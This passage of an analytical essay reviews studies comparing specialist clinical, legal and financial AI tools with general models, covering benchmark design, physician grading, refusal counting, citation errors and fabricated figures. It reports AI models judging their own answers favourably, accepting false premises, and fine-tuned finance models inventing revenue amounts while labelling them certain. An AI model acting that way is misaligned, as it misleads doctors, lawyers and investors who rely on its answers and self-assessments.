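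Feng, Patel and colleagues found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 queries from OpenEvidence's own users and showed physicians two answers at a time. OpenEvidence came out ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The main measure was the win difference:

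$$\text{win difference}=\frac{W-L}{N}$$

*W* is the number of comparisons in which physicians preferred the system, *L* is the number in which they preferred its rival, and *N* is the total, including ties. On accuracy, the win difference was 24.7 points for OpenEvidence (95% interval 18.4 to 30.8), −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

A win difference doesn't measure how many answers were right. Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%. They rated the two about equal in the other 40%, where both answers may have been right or both wrong. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers rated "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy lead over GPT-5.5 shrank to 9.6 points, and its leads over Claude and Gemini were 2.8 and 0.2 points. Most of the strong preferences therefore went against GPT-5.5, which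 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons.

The studies differed in almost every choice a tester has to make:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of physician queries | A hospital's general chatbot | OpenEvidence |
| Number of queries | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians grading | 12 | 149, matched to the question's specialty |
| Scoring | Each answer alone, against a rubric | Two answers side by side |
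| Access to clinical products | By hand, in a browser | OpenEvidence's programming interface |
| Who collected the data | The researchers | OpenEvidence |

Both teams sent the questions to the general models through the developers' APIs, with web search on and randomness turned down. Feng and colleagues used little medical prompting, so their results do not show those models' best performance.

### Where the questions came from

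OpenEvidence covers all of medicine, so the question about lisinopril in pregnancy is in-domain for it. Feng and colleagues give a very similar sample question, on whether oral fluconazole, an antifungal drug, is contraindicated in pregnancy and what to use instead. Adjacent questions for a product like this involve a different task, such as writing a letter or translating instructions for a patient.

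Feng and colleagues excluded requests for translation, documentation and summarisation, as well as follow-up turns and non-English queries. Their result therefore applies to single questions that ask for clinical evidence or advice, which is what OpenEvidence is for.

The NYU queries seem to have been more varied. The full set is private, but the blogger galsapir (2026), in *A bitter lesson for medicine, or a benchmark problem?*, quotes the one example in the article, a request for a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain. Galsapir objects that nobody uses a reference tool to write patient handouts and that the study didn't assess citations, which are a large part of such a tool's value. These objections are a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of how well such tools look up evidence. But a hospital whose doctors would ask the product for handouts still needs to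 know how it handles those requests.

Doctors also choose a tool to suit the question, which shapes each tool's logs. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, the logs of OpenEvidence and of a hospital chatbot will each contain mostly questions that suit that tool. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also say that OpenEvidence's lead should not be very surprising, since the company tuned the product for its users.

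They also repeated the comparison on 187 questions from HealthBench, which comes close to testing OpenEvidence outside its usual traffic. Its accuracy win difference was 14.1 points, compared with 24.7 on its own queries, and its lead was smaller on the other four measures too. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the 10.6-point drop in accuracy runs from about −2 to 23, so the drop could be due to chance. The accuracy measure is also based on physicians' preferences, so it could fall without any change in how often OpenEvidence is right.

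The source of the questions can't explain the whole disagreement, because both studies used HealthBench and still disagreed. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the NYU study, reported HealthBench scores of 97.0% for GPT-5 and 74.3% for OpenEvidence. AI judges scored those answers against rubrics, whereas Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers directly.

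The products had also changed. For the published article, Vishwanath and colleagues ran newer general models in February 2026 but used MedQA and HealthBench answers they had collected from the clinical products between September and November 2025. They collected new answers from the products for the 100 physician queries, so that part of the comparison is fairer.

*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports another explanation from Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, who said that NYU's physicians asked short questions while Feng and colleagues used far longer ones. This is hard to check while the NYU queries are private, but the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print are all single sentences or phrases of no more than about 30 words.

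### Graders and what they preferred

Physicians agreed with one another only modestly in both studies. In the NYU study, Krippendorff's alpha for individual answers was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, and all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products overall. In the study by Feng and colleagues, weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four measures and 0.09 on verifiability. One physician's rating is therefore weak evidence about an answer, though averages over many answers can still be reliable.

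OpenEvidence's lowest score in the NYU study was 2.84, for clarity. If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". The physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers only partly support this. Thirteen comments on OpenEvidence described disorganised answers, but 12 described missing safety-critical information, compared with 10 for the three general models combined. These counts are only a rough guide, because comments were optional and the researchers sorted them into categories afterwards.

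Feng and colleagues gave each physician questions in their own specialty, which should make judgements of accuracy more reliable. However, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or in OpenEvidence.

About half of the 149 raters had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised its style, even though the researchers hid the names and displayed all answers in the same format. Account holders gave OpenEvidence an accuracy win difference of 33.8 points and the other raters gave it 22.6, so familiarity may explain part of the lead but probably not all of it. Answer length doesn't explain it either, since OpenEvidence led by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter.

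### How the NYU study counted refusals

UpToDate refused 19% of the 100 NYU queries, Google's AI Overview refused 6%, and the other systems refused 1% to 3%. Vishwanath and colleagues offered these refusal rates as a proxy for how the systems handled uncertainty, after a peer reviewer complained that the study did not assess it.

According to galsapir, the article excludes refusals from the quality scores and tests significance on only the 74 queries that all six systems answered. The counts are consistent with this. Six systems and 100 queries make 600 possible answers, and galsapir says about 568 were scored. UpToDate and Google account for 25 of the roughly 32 missing answers, and the rest could easily have come from the other four systems.

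UpToDate's average score of 3.17 excludes its refusals. If each refusal had received the lowest score, 1, the average would have been about 2.76. Excluding refusals avoids that drop but gives UpToDate no credit for declining questions it would have got wrong. Reporting refusals and the average score separately, as Vishwanath and colleagues did, is better than combining them, but a buyer also needs to see which questions the product refused.

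The 26 queries that dropped out of the significance tests may be the most informative about questions just outside a product's specialty. If a product declined requests outside its scope, those requests would drop out of the comparison, and the ranking would rest only on queries that every system answered.

### Objections from reviewers and companies

The first version Vishwanath and colleagues submitted, in December 2025, had no physician queries. It used only MedQA and HealthBench, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grading the answers. One reviewer called this circular, because OpenAI had also made HealthBench and the top-scoring model, GPT-5. The reviewer also objected that the general models might have seen the public questions in training, and that typing questions into a browser exposes the clinical products to hidden instructions and length limits.

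In response, the researchers added the 100 private queries and the 12 physicians, and replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They kept the browser because the products had no public programming interface. They declined the reviewer's suggestion to match the length or format of the answers, arguing that both are part of what clinicians experience. The reviewer still thought it somewhat circular to use the tested models as judges, and the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' grades as their primary evidence. They also limited their conclusion about general models to "particular tasks".

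OpenEvidence demanded that the study be retracted. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the study compared models that had the test answers in their training data with one whose developer had chosen to leave them out. Kucharski writes in *Benchmark bickering* that the company also gave an example in which its answer scored 20% lower on HealthBench for lacking a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, said that AI judges reward "family resemblance".

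These are serious objections to the MedQA and HealthBench results, but they don't explain the result on the NYU queries, which were never public and were graded by physicians. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not been open about how they selected those queries. OpenEvidence has also used examination scores in its own favour. In 2025 it announced a perfect score on the US licensing examination, and in September 2026, three months after criticising the use of MedQA, it announced a model that scored 100% on MedQA, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

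Both studies involve possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence said it had refused the NYU researchers' request for access to its system to power a competing product. Oermann told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's policies. The disclosures in the 2025 preprint by Vishwanath and colleagues include Oermann's consulting for Google, which makes Gemini.

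OpenEvidence approached Feng and colleagues three days after the *Nature Medicine* article appeared. It helped to plan the data collection, supplied the queries, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers was affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. These steps protect the analysis but can't correct for a choice of questions that favours one product.

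### A test with questions from neither product

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) avoids that problem by taking its cases from consultations that primary care doctors sent to specialists. Experts rated how harmful each possible recommendation would be. Results added in July 2026 cover four clinical products, including OpenEvidence but not UpToDate. Palmer reports that the clinical products made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

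This result supports Feng and colleagues on clinical advice without using OpenEvidence's own traffic. It conflicts with the NYU physicians' comments, in which OpenEvidence had the most safety-critical omissions. Both results could be right if OpenEvidence is thorough on questions about managing a case but less thorough on the wider range of requests that doctors send to a chatbot. No one has tested this by giving both sets of questions to the same systems and having the same physicians grade the answers.

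### When AI judges replace physicians

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers that the physicians had seen. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ordered the other systems differently. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Four systems make six pairs, so

$$\tau=\frac{S-D}{6}$$

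where *S* is the number of pairs that both judges put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Averaged over the five measures, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three models into a jury gave −0.067, so adding judges did not solve the problem.

This is a reason for caution about the HealthBench scores in the NYU study, which also came from a panel of general models that were being tested. But the AI judges in the study by Feng and colleagues still preferred OpenEvidence to their own developers' models overall, so favouritism alone probably doesn't explain why OpenEvidence did badly on HealthBench. The format may matter too, since those judges had only a general description of each measure, while Zhao and colleagues gave their grader specific criteria.

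Feng and colleagues call the AI judges "overconfident" because the judges reported more extreme win differences than the physicians did. This differs from overconfidence in the calibration sense. Measuring that would require the judges to state how likely each verdict was to be right.

### Real references and unsupported claims

Search products seem to have largely solved the problem of invented references, which fine-tuned models have. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. The study did not check whether the references supported the claims they were cited for.

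*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early evaluations, also found no invented citations, but it did find errors of interpretation in answers with accurate citations. OpenEvidence performed best on structured questions covered by guidelines, and its performance varied between clinical fields. In the NYU study, physicians flagged invented or unsupported content at similar rates in all six systems, though 100 queries are too few to rule out a modest difference. Neither June study checked whether the citations supported the claims.

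### Why neither study measured calibration

Neither study recorded how confident the systems were in their answers. The clinical products don't show token probabilities, but the researchers could have asked every system to state its confidence. The NYU team could then have compared stated confidence with its right-or-wrong verdicts on MedQA and with its grades on the physician queries, counting 3 or 4 as acceptable and 1 or 2 as unacceptable. Feng and colleagues would also have needed to judge whether each answer was right, because a preference between two answers doesn't establish that either is right.

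UpToDate's refusal rate doesn't measure its calibration. A product may refuse because it lacks evidence, because a rule forbids the topic or because the request isn't a clinical question, and only the first reason reflects uncertainty. A tester would need to know how the product would have answered to judge whether it was right to refuse.

Nadler argues that doctors can judge OpenEvidence's accuracy themselves by starting with questions whose answers they know, then moving on to unfamiliar ones. But a doctor who does this learns how accurate it is on the familiar questions, and may then trust it too much on others. Harvard Medical School reports that clinicians often use OpenEvidence to explore treatments outside their own specialty, where they are less able to notice a mistake.

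In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which gives each answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. The grade describes the evidence rather than the chance that the answer is right, so an answer based on a strong trial can still be wrong if the model misreads the trial. A hospital could test whether the grades are useful as a measure of confidence by having physicians mark a sample of answers right or wrong, without seeing the grades, and checking whether A answers are right more often than C answers. The test would cover both evidence questions and the letters, handouts and follow-ups that Feng and colleagues left out.

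## Legal research tools and questions outside their strongest coverage

Like OpenEvidence, the main legal research tools retrieve sources and link their answers to them. The legal tools search the vendor's own database of cases, statutes and commentary. A vendor may define a tool's scope as all of American law, so few legal questions fall just outside it by topic. The closest equivalents are questions that depend on a particular jurisdiction, concern recently changed law, or assume a rule or case that doesn't exist.

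### Real cases that don't support the answer

Search can return the wrong passage in any field, but in law even a passage that matches the question closely may not apply. It may come from another state, a later court may have overruled it, or it may report what one side argued rather than what the court decided. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give an example from LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI. In an answer about police searches of cars, the tool presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the case that overruled *Arturo D.*

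A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from both Westlaw and LexisNexis gave answers that sounded reasonable but often cited cases that didn't support the stated principle.

Magesh and colleagues graded answers on correctness and groundedness. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information. A correct answer was grounded if its sources supported its key statements, ungrounded if it gave no sources for them, and misgrounded if it cited a source that didn't support them. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave irrelevant information or left out the sources.

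This definition covers much more than fabrication, but vendors have often used "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which could be true as long as each link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations.

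*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes checking whether the authority offered for each important claim supports it, given the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings. A tester could record which of these conditions failed to distinguish errors about jurisdiction or date from simple misreadings.

### The Stanford study of 2024 products

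Research on this problem began with general models that had no access to a legal database. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of them and Llama 2 on 88%, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, an article in the online journal LLRX. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases.

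Magesh and colleagues then tested whether tools with a database did better. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the study, so that they couldn't choose questions according to the results. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products: Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases and statutes, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without search. The researchers graded the answers by hand, and a separate grader agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 (kappa 0.77).

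The table gives the share of answers that contained a hallucination, calculated from the published counts.

| Type of question (number) | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 43% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Specific jurisdiction or time (70) | 49% | 19% | 26% | 41% |
| False premise (22) | 9% | 18% | 5% | 23% |
| Factual recall (30) | 57% | 3% | 13% | 17% |
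| All (202) | 43% | 17% | 17% | 33% |

The Westlaw tool appears to have used GPT-4, so those two columns come closest to comparing a product with its underlying model. Westlaw's rate was about 8 points higher on questions about a specific jurisdiction or time than on general questions, and GPT-4's was about 6 points higher. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that 2-point difference is more than 20 points, so the study gives no real evidence that the product's rate rose more than the model's. Lexis+ AI did about equally well on both types of question.

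Ask Practical Law AI looks like an exception. It had the narrowest document collection, and its hallucination rate nearly doubled on questions about a specific jurisdiction or time. It also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of all questions. Counting only complete answers, its hallucination rate was 29% on general questions (11 of 38) and 64% on questions about a specific jurisdiction or time (18 of 28).

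Most of this gap probably comes from the mix of questions. Half of the tool's complete answers to general questions were to simple requests to state a rule, such as the four factors in fair use, and only 2 of those 19 answers contained a hallucination. On bar exam questions, which are also general, the tool hallucinated in 9 of 15 complete answers, or 60%. A tester who compared only the two overall rates could easily mistake the effect of harder questions for an effect of leaving the tool's coverage.

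Every system hallucinated on some questions whose answers had changed because of a recent ruling. Of 11 such questions, GPT-4 hallucinated on 9, Westlaw on 6 and each of the other two on 3. Having the right document did not always prevent errors. Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws, a standard the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited three articles that discussed the change, one with the phrase "Overturning of Roe" in its title.

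The researchers identified likely causes of each hallucination by comparing the answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. A hallucination could have more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's, so a larger database would probably have fixed few of Westlaw's errors. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include a false statement.

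The questions were hard by design, so these percentages don't estimate how often lawyers met hallucinations in ordinary work, even in 2024.

### The vendors' replies and the age of the figures

Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had shown a lower hallucination rate, and LexisNexis also disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Neither company published the data behind its objections. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' first three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, and granted access only after they released their initial results.

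The legal scholar Damien Charlotin makes a stronger objection in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. Charlotin calls the study good but says it was already out of date when it appeared, and that people who cite it against vendors in 2026 are "foolish and cringe". Legal products and general models have both improved greatly since then. Charlotin is right about the percentages, which describe products from the spring of 2024 and shouldn't guide a purchase now. But the method is still useful, and the same kinds of error appear in later tests and court cases.

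Charlotin's article compares archived copies of vendors' web pages and finds that several companies have retreated from earlier promises. LexisNexis changed the title of a 2024 post from "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" to one that describes the citations as "Trustworthy", and removed the opening paragraph that repeated the original claim. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had said that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters later said that CoCounsel reduces hallucinations and told users to verify everything.

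Not every vendor overclaimed. Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey, another legal AI company, had ever promised answers without hallucinations, and Harvey published figures on its own hallucination rate in 2024. More careful marketing is welcome, but buyers can't learn from it how often a tool is wrong.

### Later tests across jurisdictions

In a July 2025 test, the evaluation company Vals AI found ChatGPT about as accurate as the legal tools Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack. LLRX reports that the legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate, ChatGPT 80% and a group of lawyers 69%. ChatGPT could search the web, unlike GPT-4 in the Stanford study, so access to documents may explain much of the specialist tools' earlier advantage.

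Accuracy in the Vals test fell by 14 points on questions that required a survey of the law in all fifty states. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested such surveys in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular state's unemployment insurance law contained a certain provision. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

Westlaw found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were correct. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions, but 69% of its "yes" answers were correct. One question asked whether a state could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw wrongly answered yes for 20 states, in some cases because it treated real, closely related laws on deducting child support as if they covered food stamp debts.

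These scores call for some caution. Several of the researchers had helped build STARA, a rival tool that scored 83%. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background the other tools received. The answer key, which came from US Department of Labor lawyers, was also incomplete. Of the 181 provisions STARA reported that weren't in the key, 135 were correct, and correcting for this raised its accuracy to 92%.

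Afane and colleagues didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way. But on three sample questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives turned out to be right. If that share held for all questions, a correction would raise Westlaw's accuracy by at most about four points.

The way a lawyer phrases a request can also change the answer. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, it changed 12 of its 24 answers, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw answered "yes" for all 24 both times and was wrong on 7.

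General models also handle the law of some places better than others. *Place Matters* (Curran et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same legal scenarios, changing only the location. Hallucination rates were 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, according to LLRX. An American legal tool that did badly on Sydney leases might therefore be no worse there than a general model. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), human respondents beat every general model on a legal research task, though the models included ones as old as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

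The most recent of these studies, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), covers European law. It examined eight research systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four general models. The 317 questions concerned the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. An answer counted as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or didn't support at least one of its claims.

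The best system overall, GPT-5 with a keyword search, hallucinated in 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil code answers. Systems using the small model Llama 3.1 8B had the worst rates, 48% and 46%. The best system's GDPR answers contained about 18 claims each, and on average 1.5% were unsupported or contradicted. A firm that checks whole answers would see a much higher error rate than one that counts claims.

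Hallucination rates also differed between experts' and ordinary citizens' questions, but the direction depended on the model. With the keyword search and Llama, 26% of the answers to experts' civil code questions contained a hallucination, compared with 80% for questions from ordinary citizens. With GPT-5 and the same search, the rates were 12% for experts' questions and 3% for citizens'. Only three of the 317 questions were specific to a jurisdiction or time, so the study can't show how these systems handle law from outside their collection.

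### Questions with a false premise

The Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues and the study by Das and colleagues seem to disagree about questions with false premises. Magesh and colleagues found that accuracy was highest on these questions, and that a tendency to agree with the user contributed to no more than 6% of any product's hallucinations. Das and colleagues found that these questions were especially difficult for the systems in a second set of 142 questions, written by a legal expert. On the GDPR, all six systems in that part of the study hallucinated more on false-premise questions than on general research questions. GPT-5 with the keyword search had a hallucination rate of 31% on false-premise questions and 16% on general research questions.

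The plausibility of the premises may explain some of the difference. Ten of the 22 false-premise questions in the Stanford study were absurd, including a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. The four systems hallucinated in 2 of 40 answers to these. Another ten were requests for a case holding the opposite of what a real court had decided, and the systems hallucinated in 8 of 40 answers to those. Das and colleagues cite a question about how companies must submit their assessments to a public registry under the GDPR. The regulation has no such requirement, but a busy lawyer could easily believe it did.

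GPT-4 hallucinated on 2 of the 22 Stanford questions, fewer than Lexis+ AI (4) or Westlaw (5). The numbers are too small to show that search increased hallucinations, but it may have caused one of Lexis+ AI's errors. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it described a real case by someone else. The search had probably picked that case because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. GPT-4, which had no search results to draw on, passed both questions about the judge.

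People without a lawyer may be more likely to ask questions that contain a false premise, because they often rely on popular misconceptions about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that a model accepts the mistake and bases its answer on it. Tests of legal tools for the public therefore need more false-premise questions than tests of tools for specialists.

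### False citations in court

Most of the publicised court cases over invented citations have involved general chatbots, but some have involved specialist tools. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit appeals court examined two briefs that a defence lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The lawyer was challenging a longer sentence that the defendant had received for a leading role in drug trafficking. The judges became suspicious partly because one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

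Three quotations in the main brief were false, although the authorities cited for them were real. The brief also described *United States v. Washington* as reversing a similar sentence increase, but the court had upheld it. The lawyer explained that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which the lawyer spent six hours revising. The lawyer admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations. The court refused to pay for the work on the appeal, removed the lawyer from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline.

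The task was within CoCounsel's specialty, since it concerned federal sentencing law and *Washington* was one of the court's own published decisions. The case shows that a specialist tool could still misquote real authorities in 2025 or 2026, but it isn't evidence of a weakness outside the tool's coverage. The opinion doesn't reproduce CoCounsel's original draft, so outsiders can't tell whether the error came from the search or the writing.

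Charlotin's article describes another US case, in which a lawyer defended false citations by pointing to LexisNexis's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy" for Lexis+ AI. The lawyer had to pay a $3,500 fine and report the matter to the bar.

### Measuring calibration in law

These studies of legal tools measure errors without comparing them with the tool's confidence, so a law firm can't use them to identify which answers most need checking. The Stanford researchers also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have removed the main sign of doubt that a user would see. Dahl and colleagues examined confidence, and LLRX reports that they found no correlation between how confident a model sounded and whether it was right. But they tested general models from 2023, before vendors connected such models to legal databases.

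Tests of search products also can't show whether training a model on legal text makes its confidence less reliable. To test this, a firm would need to compare a model fine-tuned on law with its base model. It could, for example, ask both models questions about New York contracts, which the fine-tuning covered, and then repeat each question for a jurisdiction it didn't cover. Changing only the jurisdiction would keep the type of question the same, whereas the type varied across the Stanford categories.

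The law of the two jurisdictions must differ on at least some of the questions. Otherwise a model that applied New York law throughout would appear competent in both. The firm should report results on those questions separately, because a specialist model trained on New York law is most likely to be confidently wrong there.

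## Financial models: invented figures and lost general competence

In finance, a fabrication is often an amount of money. A model summarising a company's report can add a revenue figure that the report never gave, and a reader who expects such figures may not notice. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) measured how often this happens in a base model and in two specialist models made from it by financial training.

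### Amounts that the source never gave

The base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general model from 2023. Li and Liu made a language version by training it on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial summaries, key points and risk lists. Their numeracy version had the same training plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. All three models then summarised 160 short synthetic texts and 80 short excerpts from 10-K filings, the annual reports US companies submit to the securities regulator. Half of the 240 texts gave no absolute figures, such as revenue in dollars, though some contained percentages.

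The table shows the share of summaries in which an automatic detector found an invented amount with a currency attached.

| Text (number) | Base model | Language version | Numeracy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts (80) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real, no amounts (40) | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with amounts (80) | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| Real, with amounts (40) | 35% | 90% | 85% |
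| All (240) | 6.3% | 82.9% | 90.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the numeracy version's overall rate as 98%, but the tables give 90.8%, or 218 of 240 summaries. The other two totals in the last row are sums of the paper's counts for each type of text, and they differ slightly from its printed overall rates of 5.4% for the base model and 82.5% for the language version.

The texts without amounts are the clearest test, because any amount in their summaries is invented. The detector flagged one of the base model's 120 summaries of these texts (0.8%), compared with 96.7% of the language version's and 90.0% of the numeracy version's. The base model's other 14 flagged summaries were of real excerpts with amounts. Li and Liu attribute these flags to the detector misreading correctly copied amounts, so the base model's true rate was probably close to zero. The detector caught 87 of the 88 checked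 summaries that two human annotators agreed contained an invented amount.

The training data for both versions included financial summaries, so this fabrication is inside their specialty. Li and Liu didn't test questions just outside it or record the models' confidence.

### The same figures for different companies

One excerpt said that Nvidia's data centre revenue rose 142% in a year but gave no amounts. The base model repeated the 142%. The language version gave revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of $1,038 million and a fall in operating income. The numeracy version gave the same revenue but growth of 11% and operating cash flow of $1,011 million.

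Many of these figures recurred in summaries of unrelated texts. The amount $1,011 million appeared in 50% of the numeracy version's summaries, and $3.3 billion appeared in 37% of the language version's. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 80% of the numeracy version's summaries and 97% of the language version's, but never in the base model's. The specialist versions seem to have learned to include revenue, growth and cash flow in a financial summary, and to fill any gap with a memorised figure. This resembles the fallback answers that Kang and colleagues found on unfamiliar questions, though Li and Liu didn't trace the figures to particular training examples.

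A bank can test for this pattern by having the model summarise a hundred unrelated reports and counting how often each amount appears. Li and Liu suggest treating any figure that appears in more than 10% of outputs, whatever the input, as a sign of memorisation. The test needs no answer key, but it would miss a model that invents a different amount each time.

### Whether numerical training made it worse

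Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations made fabrication worse. The numeracy version had 3,500 training examples and the language version only 1,000, so they trained a third version on 3,500 language examples to separate the effect of content from the effect of volume. This third version invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, 26.2 percentage points lower than the numeracy version.

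But on synthetic texts this third version kept repeating one sentence until it ran out of space, so it had less space in which to invent things. Li and Liu accept that this lowered its rate, yet they treat the 26.2-point gap as unaffected. The gap is calculated from that same rate, 64.6%, so it is probably too large.

Another reason for doubt is that the numeracy version did worse than the language version only on synthetic texts with amounts. On the 80 real excerpts it did better, with a rate of 77.5% compared with 90%. The study is therefore strong evidence that training on financial language made this model invent amounts, but much weaker evidence that the calculations made the problem worse.

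Training on calculations alone improved the model's arithmetic. The trained version came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the base model did so on none. Better arithmetic doesn't help when the text has no figures to calculate from.

A bank could miss the damage if it tested only extraction. On an automatic five-point quality score, the language version improved from 3.8 to 4.9 at extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 at extracting risk factors. Only its summaries got worse, falling from 4.7 to 1.6. Each score is an average over ten examples, but the drop in summaries is too large to dismiss.

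These results come from one older 7-billion-parameter model, a small synthetic training set and mostly synthetic test texts. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found less extreme results in three published finance models. Hu and colleagues took 1,000 financial questions, removed the numbers needed to answer them, and asked the models to reply "None" if a question was unanswerable. Fin-R1, DianJin-R1 and XuanYuan-FinX1 gave a number anyway in 25% to 31% of cases, within the range of eight general models (18% to 39%). The explicit option to reply "None" may partly explain the contrast with Li and Liu. Hu and colleagues didn't test the base models from which the finance models were trained, so finance training may still have changed the rate.

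The models also had to label their answers as certain or uncertain. Fin-R1 labeled practically every number it invented as certain. XuanYuan-FinX1 labeled about a fifth of its invented numbers as uncertain, a larger share than any other model in the test. A buyer therefore can't infer how one finance model will indicate uncertainty from how another does.

### General competence after narrow training

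Financial training can also weaken abilities that it doesn't cover. In *SPEAR-MM*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) at the bank Capital One continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B on 500 billion tokens of internal business documents. The model gained 64.9 points on a factual financial task but kept an average of 69.7% of its original scores on seven general benchmarks. It kept 53.1% of its score for following instructions and 33.8% for hard mathematics. Fine-tuning on 250,000 instruction examples raised the average to 82.0%.

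Kumar (2026), in *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance*, studied the same problem across nine models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen and K2-Horizon families. These models don't write text. They receive a question with a fixed list of answers and assign a probability to each one. Kumar trained separate copies of each model on three kinds of question:

- a general decision benchmark, with 14,576 training questions;
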